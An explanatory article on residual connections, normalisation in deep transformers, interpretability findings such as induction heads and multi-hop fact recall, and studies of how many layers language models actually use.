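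A residual block computes y = x + F(x), where F stands for two or three ordinary layers. The block passes its input along almost unchanged when the weights in F are close to 0, whereas plain layers would have to learn to copy it. The derivative of y with respect to x is 1 + F′(x), and the 1 comes from the addition, whatever F does. If F′ is 0.01 in each of ten blocks, a derivative passing back through them is multiplied by 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.1. Without the additions, it would shrink by a factor of 10²⁰. The additions keep the derivative from growing or shrinking too much only if F′ is modest. An F′ of 1 in every block would multiply the derivative by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and an F′ of −1 would reduce it to 0.

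The effect was large. On ImageNet, with the same number of parameters in each pair, the error rates were as follows.

| Layers | Plain network | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 34 | 28.5% | 25.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the error of residual networks on new images fell from 8.75 per cent with 20 layers to 6.97 per cent with 56 and 6.43 per cent with 110. A network with 1,202 layers also trained without difficulty, reaching an error below 0.1 per cent on its training images, but its error on new images was 7.93 per cent. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed the higher error to overfitting on a small dataset.

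Residual connections don't always fully solve the problem. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* reports a 2019 experiment with simplified networks. Going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss about 3.5 times as high without residual connections and 1.5 times as high with them. Researchers also haven't settled why residual connections work so well. The open route for derivatives explains how they prevent vanishing gradients, but the plain networks of 2015 apparently didn't have that problem. In that case, the benefit may have come from starting each block close to a function that changes its input little. Another view is that a residual network behaves like a collection of mostly short paths.

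### How deep can networks be now?

Transformers also use residual connections, but how well these carry the gradient depends heavily on where the normalisation goes. The original transformer normalised after each addition. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, show why this is a problem in deep models. If x and F(x) are about equally long and point in unrelated directions, their sum is about √2 times as long as either. Normalisation shrinks the sum back to its earlier length, and so shrinks the derivative along the direct route by a factor of √2 at every addition. After 100 additions the derivative has shrunk by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, so the gradient can vanish despite the residual connections.

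Most language models now normalise only the input to F, which leaves the direct route untouched. This makes training more reliable, but later layers change the residual stream proportionally less. According to calculations in *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), the running sum in the stream keeps growing while each layer's contribution stays about the same size. If the contributions are equally long and point in unrelated directions, the hundredth layer adds a vector only about a tenth as long as the sum it joins.

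Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that this is why many late layers in language models do so little. They trained two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in where the normalisation went. With normalisation before F, the late layers barely changed the activations, and for most layers after the first, removing that layer alone hardly affected accuracy on a test of science questions. With normalisation after the addition, the early layers mattered little instead. The models are small, but the result suggests that the training set-up strongly influences which layers of a network matter most.

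The proposed fix is to divide the normalised input of layer ℓ by √ℓ, which slows the growth of the running sum. Sun and colleagues report that this improved results for models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the fix did not increase the use of later layers on any of three measures, while starting with a shallower model and adding layers during training did. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that models with the fix got worse beyond 96 layers, while the standard design stopped improving after 256 layers and was worse at 512. Models using DeepNet, an older method for very deep transformers, kept improving as layers were added, and the paper's own new method had the lowest loss at every depth.

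Chen and Wei return to normalising after the addition, but first multiply x by the total number of additions, L. Since x now far outweighs F(x), normalisation hardly shrinks it, and over 1,024 additions the direct route keeps more than 99.9 per cent of its strength. They trained language models this way with 1,024 layers, counting attention and feedforward parts separately (512 by the usual count). The average score on 14 benchmarks was 60.9, compared with 57.9 for the standard design at the same depth.

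A more informative comparison keeps the number of parameters at 3 billion. With the standard design, a model with 512 of these layers scored 52.3 on average and a model with 128 layers of twice the width scored 52.2, so the extra depth made almost no difference. With the new design, the 512-layer model scored 55.5. Chen and Wei take this as a sign that training difficulties had kept models from benefiting from depth. This is one team's result on private data, at a scale well below that of the leading models.

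Depth has made a more visible difference in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. Networks that control simulated robots usually have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used up to 1,024, with a residual connection around every four layers. The robots had to learn to reach given goals without demonstrations or a designed reward. With 4-layer networks, a simulated humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal. With 16 layers it walked, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall in a maze.

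In the largest runs, only the networks that evaluate actions had 1,024 layers. The actor, the network that chooses the actions, had 512 because its loss exploded at 1,024. The gains from depth also depended on how the networks learned. Temporal-difference methods, which learn partly from their own later predictions, gained nothing beyond four layers, and networks showed little sign of a gain when they learned from a fixed set of recorded experience.

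Wang and colleagues also checked whether deep networks did better only because they explored more and so collected better data. They had one network collect experience, then trained both a deep and a shallow network on it. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. So depth helped with learning as well as exploration, but it helped with learning only when the data came from a deep network's exploration.

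### What training leaves open

Backpropagation changes each step based only on how it affects the final error, given the current state of the other steps. In the chain of three functions, the output was too high, so w₂ had to decrease. If w₃ had been 1 instead of 3, the output would have been 1, which is too low, and w₂ would have had to increase for the same example. Whether a change to one layer reduces the error depends on what the later layers do with its output, so the layers adapt to one another.

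Sometimes a network's middle steps represent concepts people would recognise. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on facts about two families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about nationality or age. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, one hidden unit mostly distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. These distinctions were useful because they let the network apply what it learned about one family to the other. The network also got the remaining four facts right.

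A second network in the same paper had to detect whether a string of six zeros and ones was symmetrical. A person would probably compare the digits in pairs, but the network learned to give mirror-image positions equal and opposite weights. The sizes of the weights for the three pairs are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so the two halves cancel only if they match. Each of the two hidden units responds to a different 28 of the 56 asymmetrical strings. Either one can switch off the output unit, so only the output unit distinguishes symmetrical strings from all the asymmetrical ones.

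Such solutions would be less of a problem if every network learned the same ones. Networks can't be matched unit by unit, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged, and the random starting weights determine which unit takes which role. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing whole layers. For each network, they recorded how similar a layer's activations were for every pair of inputs, then compared these patterns of similarity across networks. The method reliably matched corresponding layers of image networks that started from different random weights.

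Individual units match much less closely. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared five language models trained from different random starts. They found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons (the hidden units of the feedforward parts) consistently responded to the same inputs across models. The two findings are compatible because two layers can hold much the same information but divide it differently among their units. An explanation of a particular unit will therefore often apply to only one trained network, while a description of what a whole layer represents is more likely to apply to another network of the same design.

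## What do the middle steps do?

The hidden unit that separated English from Italian people in the family-tree network was easy to interpret because the network was tiny. Researchers have since traced how features affect one another in much larger networks. A circuit is a set of connected features or units that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation. To test a proposed circuit, researchers find an intermediate result in the activations, then change it and check whether the output changes as it should if the circuit is right. They need to make the change because a network may compute something that no later step uses.

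### From curves to cars

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces several circuits in InceptionV1, an image network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Its best-supported case is curve detectors, units that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to one orientation, and together the units cover the full circle. Their main inputs are simpler detectors of curves and lines in earlier layers. A 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image, connects a simple curve detector to a full one. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the full detector adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at every point of a longer one. Simple detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points.

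Olah and colleagues tested this account by setting all the weights of such a circuit by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. They also generated images to activate the units as strongly as possible, and these consisted of curves. Many smaller weights into the same units remain unexplained. Later layers use the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

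A longer circuit recognises dogs' heads over four layers. One pathway responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, and each suppresses the other. A later layer combines them into units that respond to a head facing either way. A unit for a head with a neck responds only when the head is on the correct side, although the network could have used a cruder unit that responds to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

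The car detector, in one of the later layers, combines window detectors at the top of its field of view with wheel detectors at the bottom. The next layer spreads this information over several units that mostly respond to dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car unit. This is called superposition. Olah and colleagues suggest that it saves units and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The evidence for the dog and car circuits comes mainly from reading the weights, and as of 2020 the team had not published tests that edited the dog circuit's weights.

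### Copying and choosing names

In language models, the simplest well-understood circuit continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) described it in small transformers without feedforward parts. The circuit needs two attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Suppose the text so far is "Zor Quil met Ana Zor", with each word as one token. At each position, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous position and adds a record of the token there.

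| Position | Token | Record added by the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zor | none |
| 2 | Quil | follows "Zor" |
| 3 | met | follows "Quil" |
| 4 | Ana | follows "met" |
| 5 | Zor | follows "Ana" |

At position 5, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, forms a query that matches the record "follows Zor". The head attends to position 2 and copies "Quil", which makes "Quil" the likely next token. The mechanism works for invented names because it depends only on the repetition.

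One ordinary attention layer can't do this. Before the first layer, the vector at position 2 contains only "Quil" and its position, so a key computed from it can't match a query about "Zor". Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by changing the architecture so that each key could include the previous token. During training, one-layer models with this change showed a sudden improvement in using earlier text that ordinary one-layer models did not.

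Induction is also part of a larger circuit in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues found that some heads detect the second "John", partly through induction. Later heads move this information to the end of the sentence, where it directs attention away from "John". A final group of heads then attends to "Mary" and copies it. To test the circuit, the researchers removed chosen heads by replacing their outputs with averages from other sentences. When they removed the main copying heads, other heads that had contributed little took over most of the copying. A head can therefore matter in normal operation even if removing it barely changes the answer.

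### Dallas, Texas, Austin

These circuits use information from the text itself, but other questions require the model to combine facts it learned during training. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

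*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found evidence that the model gets from Dallas to "Austin" in two ways, through Texas and by a shortcut that skips Texas. The researchers traced which features contributed to the answer, using a more interpretable approximation of the model. On the path through Texas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promote the names of capitals in general. This group and the Texas features together promote "Austin".

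The researchers then intervened in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the group that promotes capitals largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the group that promotes capitals and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed that group directly, the model continued with words that weren't capitals.

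The most informative test replaced the intermediate result. Lindsey and colleagues took the features for California from a prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt, and suppressed the features for Texas. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still contained "Dallas" and the shortcut should still have favoured "Austin". Replacing Texas with a place that wasn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention. The experiment shows that the intermediate result can determine the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributes when nobody intervenes.

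A single example also doesn't show how common such chaining is. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Sohee Yang and colleagues (2024) tested for two steps in many prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They first tested whether mentioning the song made the activations favour its singer, Stevie Wonder. They then tested whether strengthening this intermediate result brought the model's answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names him. For some types of relation, they found evidence of both steps in more than 80 per cent of prompts, but on average the evidence was substantial only for the first step. Larger models did better on the first step but not the second.

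### When the second step comes too late

A model may know both facts and still fail to combine them. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues investigated why in *Hopping Too Late* (2024), using questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Here John Lennon is the bridge entity, which connects the song to the answer, Yoko Ono. They started with 82,020 questions and removed those that a model could answer from only part of the wording. For example, they removed this question if a model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is".

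They copied activations from each layer into a separate prompt that led the model to describe them, and recorded the first layer whose description named the right person. The table gives the average of these layers for questions the models answered correctly. They read the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine" and the answer at the end of the question.

| Model | Layers in model | Bridge entity first readable | Answer first readable |
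|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appears first on average, although the gap is small in the largest model. The averages leave out cases where the method couldn't read the entity at all. For the bridge entity, these cases made up between a quarter and just over half of the correctly answered questions.

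Biran and colleagues also checked whether information travels from the song title to the end of the question. They blocked attention between the two positions in seven layers at a time to see whether the answer changed, and they looked for the bridge entity at the end of the question. In 78 to 97 per cent of correctly answered questions, depending on the model, at least one method detected information passing between the positions, mostly in the middle layers.

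This order suggests how a model could fail even if it has learned both facts. A forward pass goes through each layer once. Suppose only layers 5 to 12 can retrieve the name of Lennon's spouse. If the model doesn't identify Lennon until layer 14, those layers have already run. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was correct and at 11.9 when it was wrong. The other models showed smaller differences, and in two of them the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

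To test the explanation more directly, Biran and colleagues used a method called back-patching. They saved the activations at one position in a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted them at the same position in an earlier layer, so that they passed through the layers in between a second time. This corrected the answers to 32 to 66 per cent of the questions that the model had previously got wrong, depending on the model and the position.

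These figures are easy to overinterpret because a question counted as solved if any combination of source and target layer worked. A 40-layer model has 780 combinations in which the target comes before the source, and nobody knew beforehand which one would work. Biran and colleagues say the method isn't practical for answering questions and expect that letting the model write out its reasoning would work far better. Still, the method added no new facts, so in the successful cases the model already had the information it needed. That information plausibly came too late for the model to use, though the experiment doesn't exclude other explanations.

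### Answers that appear early

Longer chains are a harder test of the idea that a model recalls each fact in turn. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three and four steps, called hops. Its counts show how often the models failed to combine facts they knew. Of the questions for which a model knew every individual fact, it answered the following shares correctly.

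| Hops | GPT-J-6B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 59% |
| 3 | 27% | 41% |
| 4 | 19% | 41% |

For two hops, the order of events matched what Biran and colleagues found. With four hops, Llama 3's final answer became readable at the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at its own position only at layer 5.6. This order would be impossible if the model had to find each entity before the next. GPT-J's averages for four hops do not show this reversal, but they come from only 42 correctly answered questions.

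Liu and colleagues propose that early layers retrieve many things associated with the words of the question, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. The model may therefore contain a candidate answer before it has worked through the chain. To test how much these early candidates matter, they replaced activations near the end of the question with activations from a run in which noise had corrupted the subject's name. In GPT-J, replacing these activations in early layers reduced the probability of the correct answer more than replacing those at the subject. In Llama 3, the stronger model, it had a much smaller effect than replacing those at the subject.

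This result makes the early readings weaker evidence against step-by-step recall. An answer may be readable early because it is common, and a model could make such a guess and still depend mostly on the chain. The analysis included only questions for which the model got both the whole question and each individual fact right, which doesn't exclude answers that are easy to guess. Liu and colleagues themselves treat sequential recall as the most likely of several routes. Their results are better evidence against the idea that models recall one fact after another on a fixed schedule than against chaining in general.

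### The same test in newer models

Two more papers support chaining. In the model examined in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the bridge entity is strongly readable by layer 5, where the model moves from the first hop to the second. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) repeats the swap experiment in a model that takes images as well as text. When the model sees a Canadian flag and is asked for the administrative division that contains the country's capital, it answers "Ottawa, Ontario". Changing only the parts of its activations related to the country changes the answer to "Athens, Attica", with the same image and question. The intervention excluded the tokens of the final answer, so it didn't simply insert that answer. In these multi-step questions, also changing the intermediate concept gave the researchers more control over the result.

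*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later and larger model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its method converts activations into words that the model is disposed to produce later. In one experiment, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about an old painting. When the model was halfway through writing "crookedly", early layers yielded words such as "arithmetic", later layers yielded "nine" and then "seven", and the last few yielded the rest of "crookedly". This sequence matches a two-step calculation, but the words alone don't establish that the nine led to the seven.

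The same paper describes interventions on a simpler task, in which the model was asked to think of a sport and then name it. The model chose soccer, but when the researchers replaced the representation of soccer with that of rugby in its activations, it answered "Rugby". They then split the representation of each concept into a component that their method could express as words, which accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a much larger remainder. Swapping the first component put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder. An intermediate result can therefore strongly affect the model's answer while making up a small part of the activations.

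Different later steps can use the same result. In an example from Anthropic's summary of this work, once "France" is active in this form, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. But much of what a language model does seems not to depend on these representations. When they were suppressed, the model could still write fluently and recall simple facts, though its more complex internal reasoning suffered.

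### Addition by two routes

A model can do arithmetic by combining separate calculations rather than following a single chain of steps. Most people add 36 and 59 by adding the ones, carrying a 1, and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead combines two calculations. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the ones digits and a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate doesn't have to be precise, because any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same result.

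The two routes can run in parallel, whereas with carrying, the tens can't be finished until the ones have been added. A parallel method may suit a network with a fixed number of layers, though the experiment doesn't show that training produced it for that reason. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the usual method of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to give such explanations from its training text, separately from learning to add.

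The model uses the same memorised entry in text that doesn't look like a sum. In one citation, it had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

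The model must also avoid outputting an intermediate sum as its answer. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote the output "9" but also contribute to the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the form of the expression, favour using the sum in the multiplication, and the model answers 27.

### Intermediate results without a word in the text

Some intermediate results are judgements about a whole passage. Lindsey and colleagues described to the model a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and mildly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom to check for, and the model suggested visual disturbances. The description never mentions pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active, with the strongest input coming from features for pregnancy. The pre-eclampsia features promoted features for other symptoms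 of the condition. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a disease of the bile ducts or gall bladder. Features for that disease were already active before the suppression.

When writing a rhyming couplet, a model may compute an intermediate result several tokens before using it. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them there and activating a feature for "green" changed the last word of the second line, but the same intervention at other positions had no effect. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) similarly found that swapping an intermediate state early in a model's reasoning often changed its answer, while swapping one near the end almost never did.

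Several features can also contribute separate parts of an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, different groups of features represent the word, the request for an opposite, and the language. The researchers could change each without changing the others. Replacing the features for size with those for temperature produced an opposite of "hot" in the right language. Replacing the request for an opposite with a request for a synonym also worked, but only when they made the new features at least about four times as strong as in an ordinary synonym prompt. The reported experiment made them six times as strong. Such a strong intervention shows what the later steps can respond to, but it is weaker evidence about how they normally work.

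### How far the cases can be generalised

In nearly all these examples, the intermediate result has a familiar name, such as Texas, nine or pre-eclampsia. This is partly because researchers look for features they can label, and are more likely to recognise and publish a chain of steps that makes sense to them. Lindsey and colleagues say that they chose successful cases, that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these accounts cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed the planning.

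The language models also often have more than one route to the answer. Spare heads take over in GPT-2 small, a shortcut connects Dallas to Austin, and an early guess can compete with a chain of recalled facts. If suppressing one step leaves the output unchanged, the step may still matter, because another route may have compensated. A successful swap is stronger evidence because it produces a specific new answer that was predicted in advance. But the Sacramento result establishes the two-step route for only one question in one model, and Yang and colleagues found that the use of such routes varied widely with the type of question.

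## How many of its steps does a network use?

The route from Dallas through Texas to Austin spans several layers, so at least some answers depend on steps taken in order, but this doesn't tell us how many of its layers a network needs. Deeper language models tend to perform better. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts compared 132 models on a public leaderboard and found that depth predicted their scores even after controlling for two measures of width. Yet other researchers have deleted up to half the layers of a language model and found that it answered general-knowledge questions about as well as before.

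Leaderboard comparisons of depth can mislead, because deeper models may also have had more or better training data. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) by training their own models on the same amount of text. They trained groups of models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, and made the deeper models in each group narrower to keep the total constant. The models that predicted text best had 5, 12 and 24 layers respectively, though most of the improvement from adding depth came with the first few layers.

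They then fine-tuned the models on tasks that recombine familiar material. In COGS, for example, a model converts a sentence into a logical formula, and a test sentence may use "hedgehog" as an object when the training sentences used it only as a subject. Deeper models did better, even when compared with shallower models that predicted ordinary text equally well. But the gains levelled off at four to six layers on COGS and at two to four on two other tasks. Extra depth also helped little with new sentence structures, such as relative clauses nested more deeply than any in training.

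Csordás and colleagues cite this paper, under an earlier title, as finding that depth does not help with compositional generalisation. That fits the result for new sentence structures, but the paper concludes that depth does help, though adding more layers soon stops helping.

### Short paths in residual networks

Doubts about how much depth contributes arose soon after the invention of residual networks. Because a signal can either pass through a residual block or go around it, two blocks give four routes, and each further block doubles the number. The derivative that travels back through two blocks splits up in the same way:

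(1 + F₁′)(1 + F₂′) = 1 + F₁′ + F₂′ + F₁′F₂′.

The 1 belongs to the route around both blocks, and the last term to the route through both.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) measured these routes in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The network has 54 blocks of two layers each, and so 2⁵⁴ routes. More than 95 per cent of the routes pass through 19 to 35 blocks. But the derivative along a route shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on it, so nearly all of the gradient came from shorter routes of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45 per cent of the total.

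A simplified calculation gives the same range. If F′ is 0.25 in every block, a route through k blocks contributes 0.25ᵏ, and there are 54!/(k!(54 − k)!) such routes. Their product is largest when k is 10 or 11, and routes of 5 to 17 blocks contribute about 97 per cent of the total. Real blocks have many derivatives, some of them negative, so this only illustrates how short routes can contribute most of the total even when long ones are far more numerous.

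Veit and his co-authors also deleted blocks after training. Removing any one layer from a 15-layer network without residual connections reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing one block from the residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the image. Removing ten blocks raised the error rate from about 6 to about 20 per cent, and removing twenty severely reduced performance. Deletion mainly destroys long routes. After ten deletions, about one in ten of the 10-block routes survives, but only about one in 2,800 of the 27-block routes. Swapping blocks also raised the error gradually.

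In another test, they trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active for each batch of examples, so no derivative could travel along a longer route. Its error was 5.96 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent for ordinary training, not a significant difference. This is good evidence that training doesn't need the long routes, but we can infer less from it about how the finished network computes. The network's output, unlike its derivatives, doesn't split exactly into a sum over routes, because the second block applies a nonlinear function to x + F₁(x) as a whole.

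If long routes matter little, a network should be able to run many of its blocks side by side. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested this on CIFAR-10 using networks with 1.7 million parameters each. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42 per cent, while two versions of the 110-layer network had 6.61 and 6.37 per cent. So most of the 110 steps didn't have to happen one after another for this task. An 8-layer network with 23 parallel functions did worse, at 7.37 per cent, so eight steps were too few.

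### Removing layers from language models

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) tried to remove as many layers as possible from transformer language models. To choose which n layers to remove, they measured the angle between the activations entering and leaving each run of n layers. They deleted the run with the smallest angle, then usually repaired the mismatch at the join with a little fine-tuning.

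The effects on their largest model, the 80-layer Llama-2-70B, depended on the task.

| Test | Task | Effect of removing layers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | Little change until 40–50% are gone, then a fall to guessing |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | Similar to MMLU |
| MMLU with chain of thought | The same questions, with written reasoning first | Similar to MMLU |
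| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | Worse with any removal |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation of a text | Worse with any removal |
| Next-token prediction | Predicting ordinary web text | Gradually worse, after fine-tuning |

In other models, MMLU scores fell to the level of random guessing after a smaller share of the layers was removed: about 35 per cent in Mistral 7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the Qwen models.

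Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers store most of the knowledge and that the deeper ones matter for reasoning. Part of the contrast may come from how the tests are scored. If the probability of the right option falls from 90 to 50 per cent, a multiple-choice score doesn't change, but the usual measure of prediction error, −ln p, rises from 0.11 to 0.69. This could explain why next-token prediction worsens while MMLU holds steady, but not the result on HellaSwag, which is also a multiple-choice test.

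A simpler method, which removes the deepest layers except the last, did about as well as the first method after fine-tuning but very badly without it. Its success after fine-tuning shows that a shorter model can be trained to work, but the original model may still have been using the deleted layers.

Changing the order of layers can be harmless too. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) found that a transformer's middle layers are surprisingly uniform, and that the model can still solve some kinds of problem when layers run in a different order or in parallel. According to Csordás and colleagues, mathematics is the exception in all such studies.

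### Refinement or composition

These results could mean that later layers mostly refine a guess the network has already formed. The alternative is composition, which leads to different predictions. In composition, each layer computes something new from the outputs of earlier layers, as the Texas features do when they promote "Austin".

| Experiment | If layers compose results | If layers refine a guess |
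|---|---|---|
| Skip a layer | Later layers add something different | The output changes, but later layers add much the same |
| Swap neighbouring layers | The computation fails | Little harm |
| Give the model a harder problem | Computation extends into later layers | The same layers do the work |
| Train a deeper model | It performs steps that a shallow one lacks | It takes smaller steps through the same computation |

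A network could also do both, composing results in some layers and refining the answer in others.

Csordás and his co-authors tested most of these predictions, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Unless they state otherwise, their results come from ten random GSM8K problems. They first measured the length of the vector each layer adds, relative to the length of the residual stream. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Steady growth of the residual stream alone would produce a smooth decline instead of a sudden drop.

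The direction of the additions changed at the same point. In much of the first half, layers tended to add vectors that pointed against the stream, partly erasing its contents. From the middle onwards, the additions mostly pointed along the stream and strengthened what was already there.

To test whether layers depend on one another, the researchers ran each problem twice, once normally and once with one layer skipped, so that its input passed unchanged to the next. They then measured how much the skip altered what each later layer added. If layer 60 normally adds a vector of length 10, and skipping layer 50 changes that vector by a vector of length 1, the effect is 0.1. They recorded the largest effect across all tokens and problems, because the model might need some layers only occasionally.

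Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less but changed the model's output about as much, so the late layers seem to make important contributions largely independently of one another. The researchers also skipped layers only for tokens up to a certain point. For most layers in the second half, this had almost no effect on the tokens after that point, so those layers were apparently not producing results for later tokens to use.

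The logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token probabilities as if they came from the last layer, gave similar results. From about the middle of the network, these early predictions quickly became more like the final one. These results are all consistent with composition in the first half of the network and refinement in the second.

Unlike the other models they examined, Qwen 3 32B appeared to use all its layers. Its early layers mostly gathered information, which layers from about the fortieth onwards combined. The researchers describe their work as a case study of Llama and Qwen models, and say the findings may not hold for others.

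### Do harder problems use more layers?

A model that builds each result on earlier ones should need more layers for a longer chain of reasoning. To check this, Csordás and his co-authors calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. For example, if layers 10, 20 and 30 had influences of 3, 2 and 1, the score would be (30 + 40 + 30)/6, or about 17. They calculated the score for 20 mathematics problems at each difficulty level and 20 multi-hop questions for each number of hops. It did not rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

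They also replaced the activations of single tokens with an uninformative average, to find out how deep into the model each one mattered. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers in a sum with several steps mattered until about the middle layers, though one might expect those for the last step to matter until later layers than those for the first. The authors say they can't explain how the models solve such problems without using more depth for the later steps.

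In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the layer at which a model switches from computing to refining, using three definitions of the switch. The table gives the results for the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on three tasks, ordered from easiest to hardest.

| Sign of the switch to refining | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
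|---|---|---|---|
| Additions start to strengthen the stream | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Difference from the final prediction falls below half its maximum | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| Top five tokens start to overlap with the final five | 61 | 59 | 60 |

Neither difficulty nor training on long chains of thought made much difference on any measure, so Hu and colleagues attribute the better reasoning of models trained this way to longer text rather than deeper computation for each token. But the location of the switch depends far more on the choice of measure than on the task. On GSM8K, the switch comes after 73 per cent of the layers by one definition and 94 per cent by another, and if it comes at 94 per cent, there is little reason to think the model underuses its depth. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures can also be unstable. For one small model, the definition based on half the maximum difference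 put the switch at layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24.

Both studies averaged over many tokens of an answer, most of which may be easy to predict even when the problem is hard. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided this by using questions with one-token answers. Each question is a story that describes family relationships, such as "Gregory is Stella's son", and ends with a sentence in which the model must fill in how two people are related. The model had to combine between two and ten relationships, with 100 stories for each number.

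In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer became readable several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, and their accuracy was poor at every length. The researchers also changed one relationship in a story and copied activations from the original version into the changed one to find where this restored the original answer. In longer stories, information about the relationship generally moved to other tokens at an earlier layer. The models thus seemed to use more layers for long stories by starting sooner.

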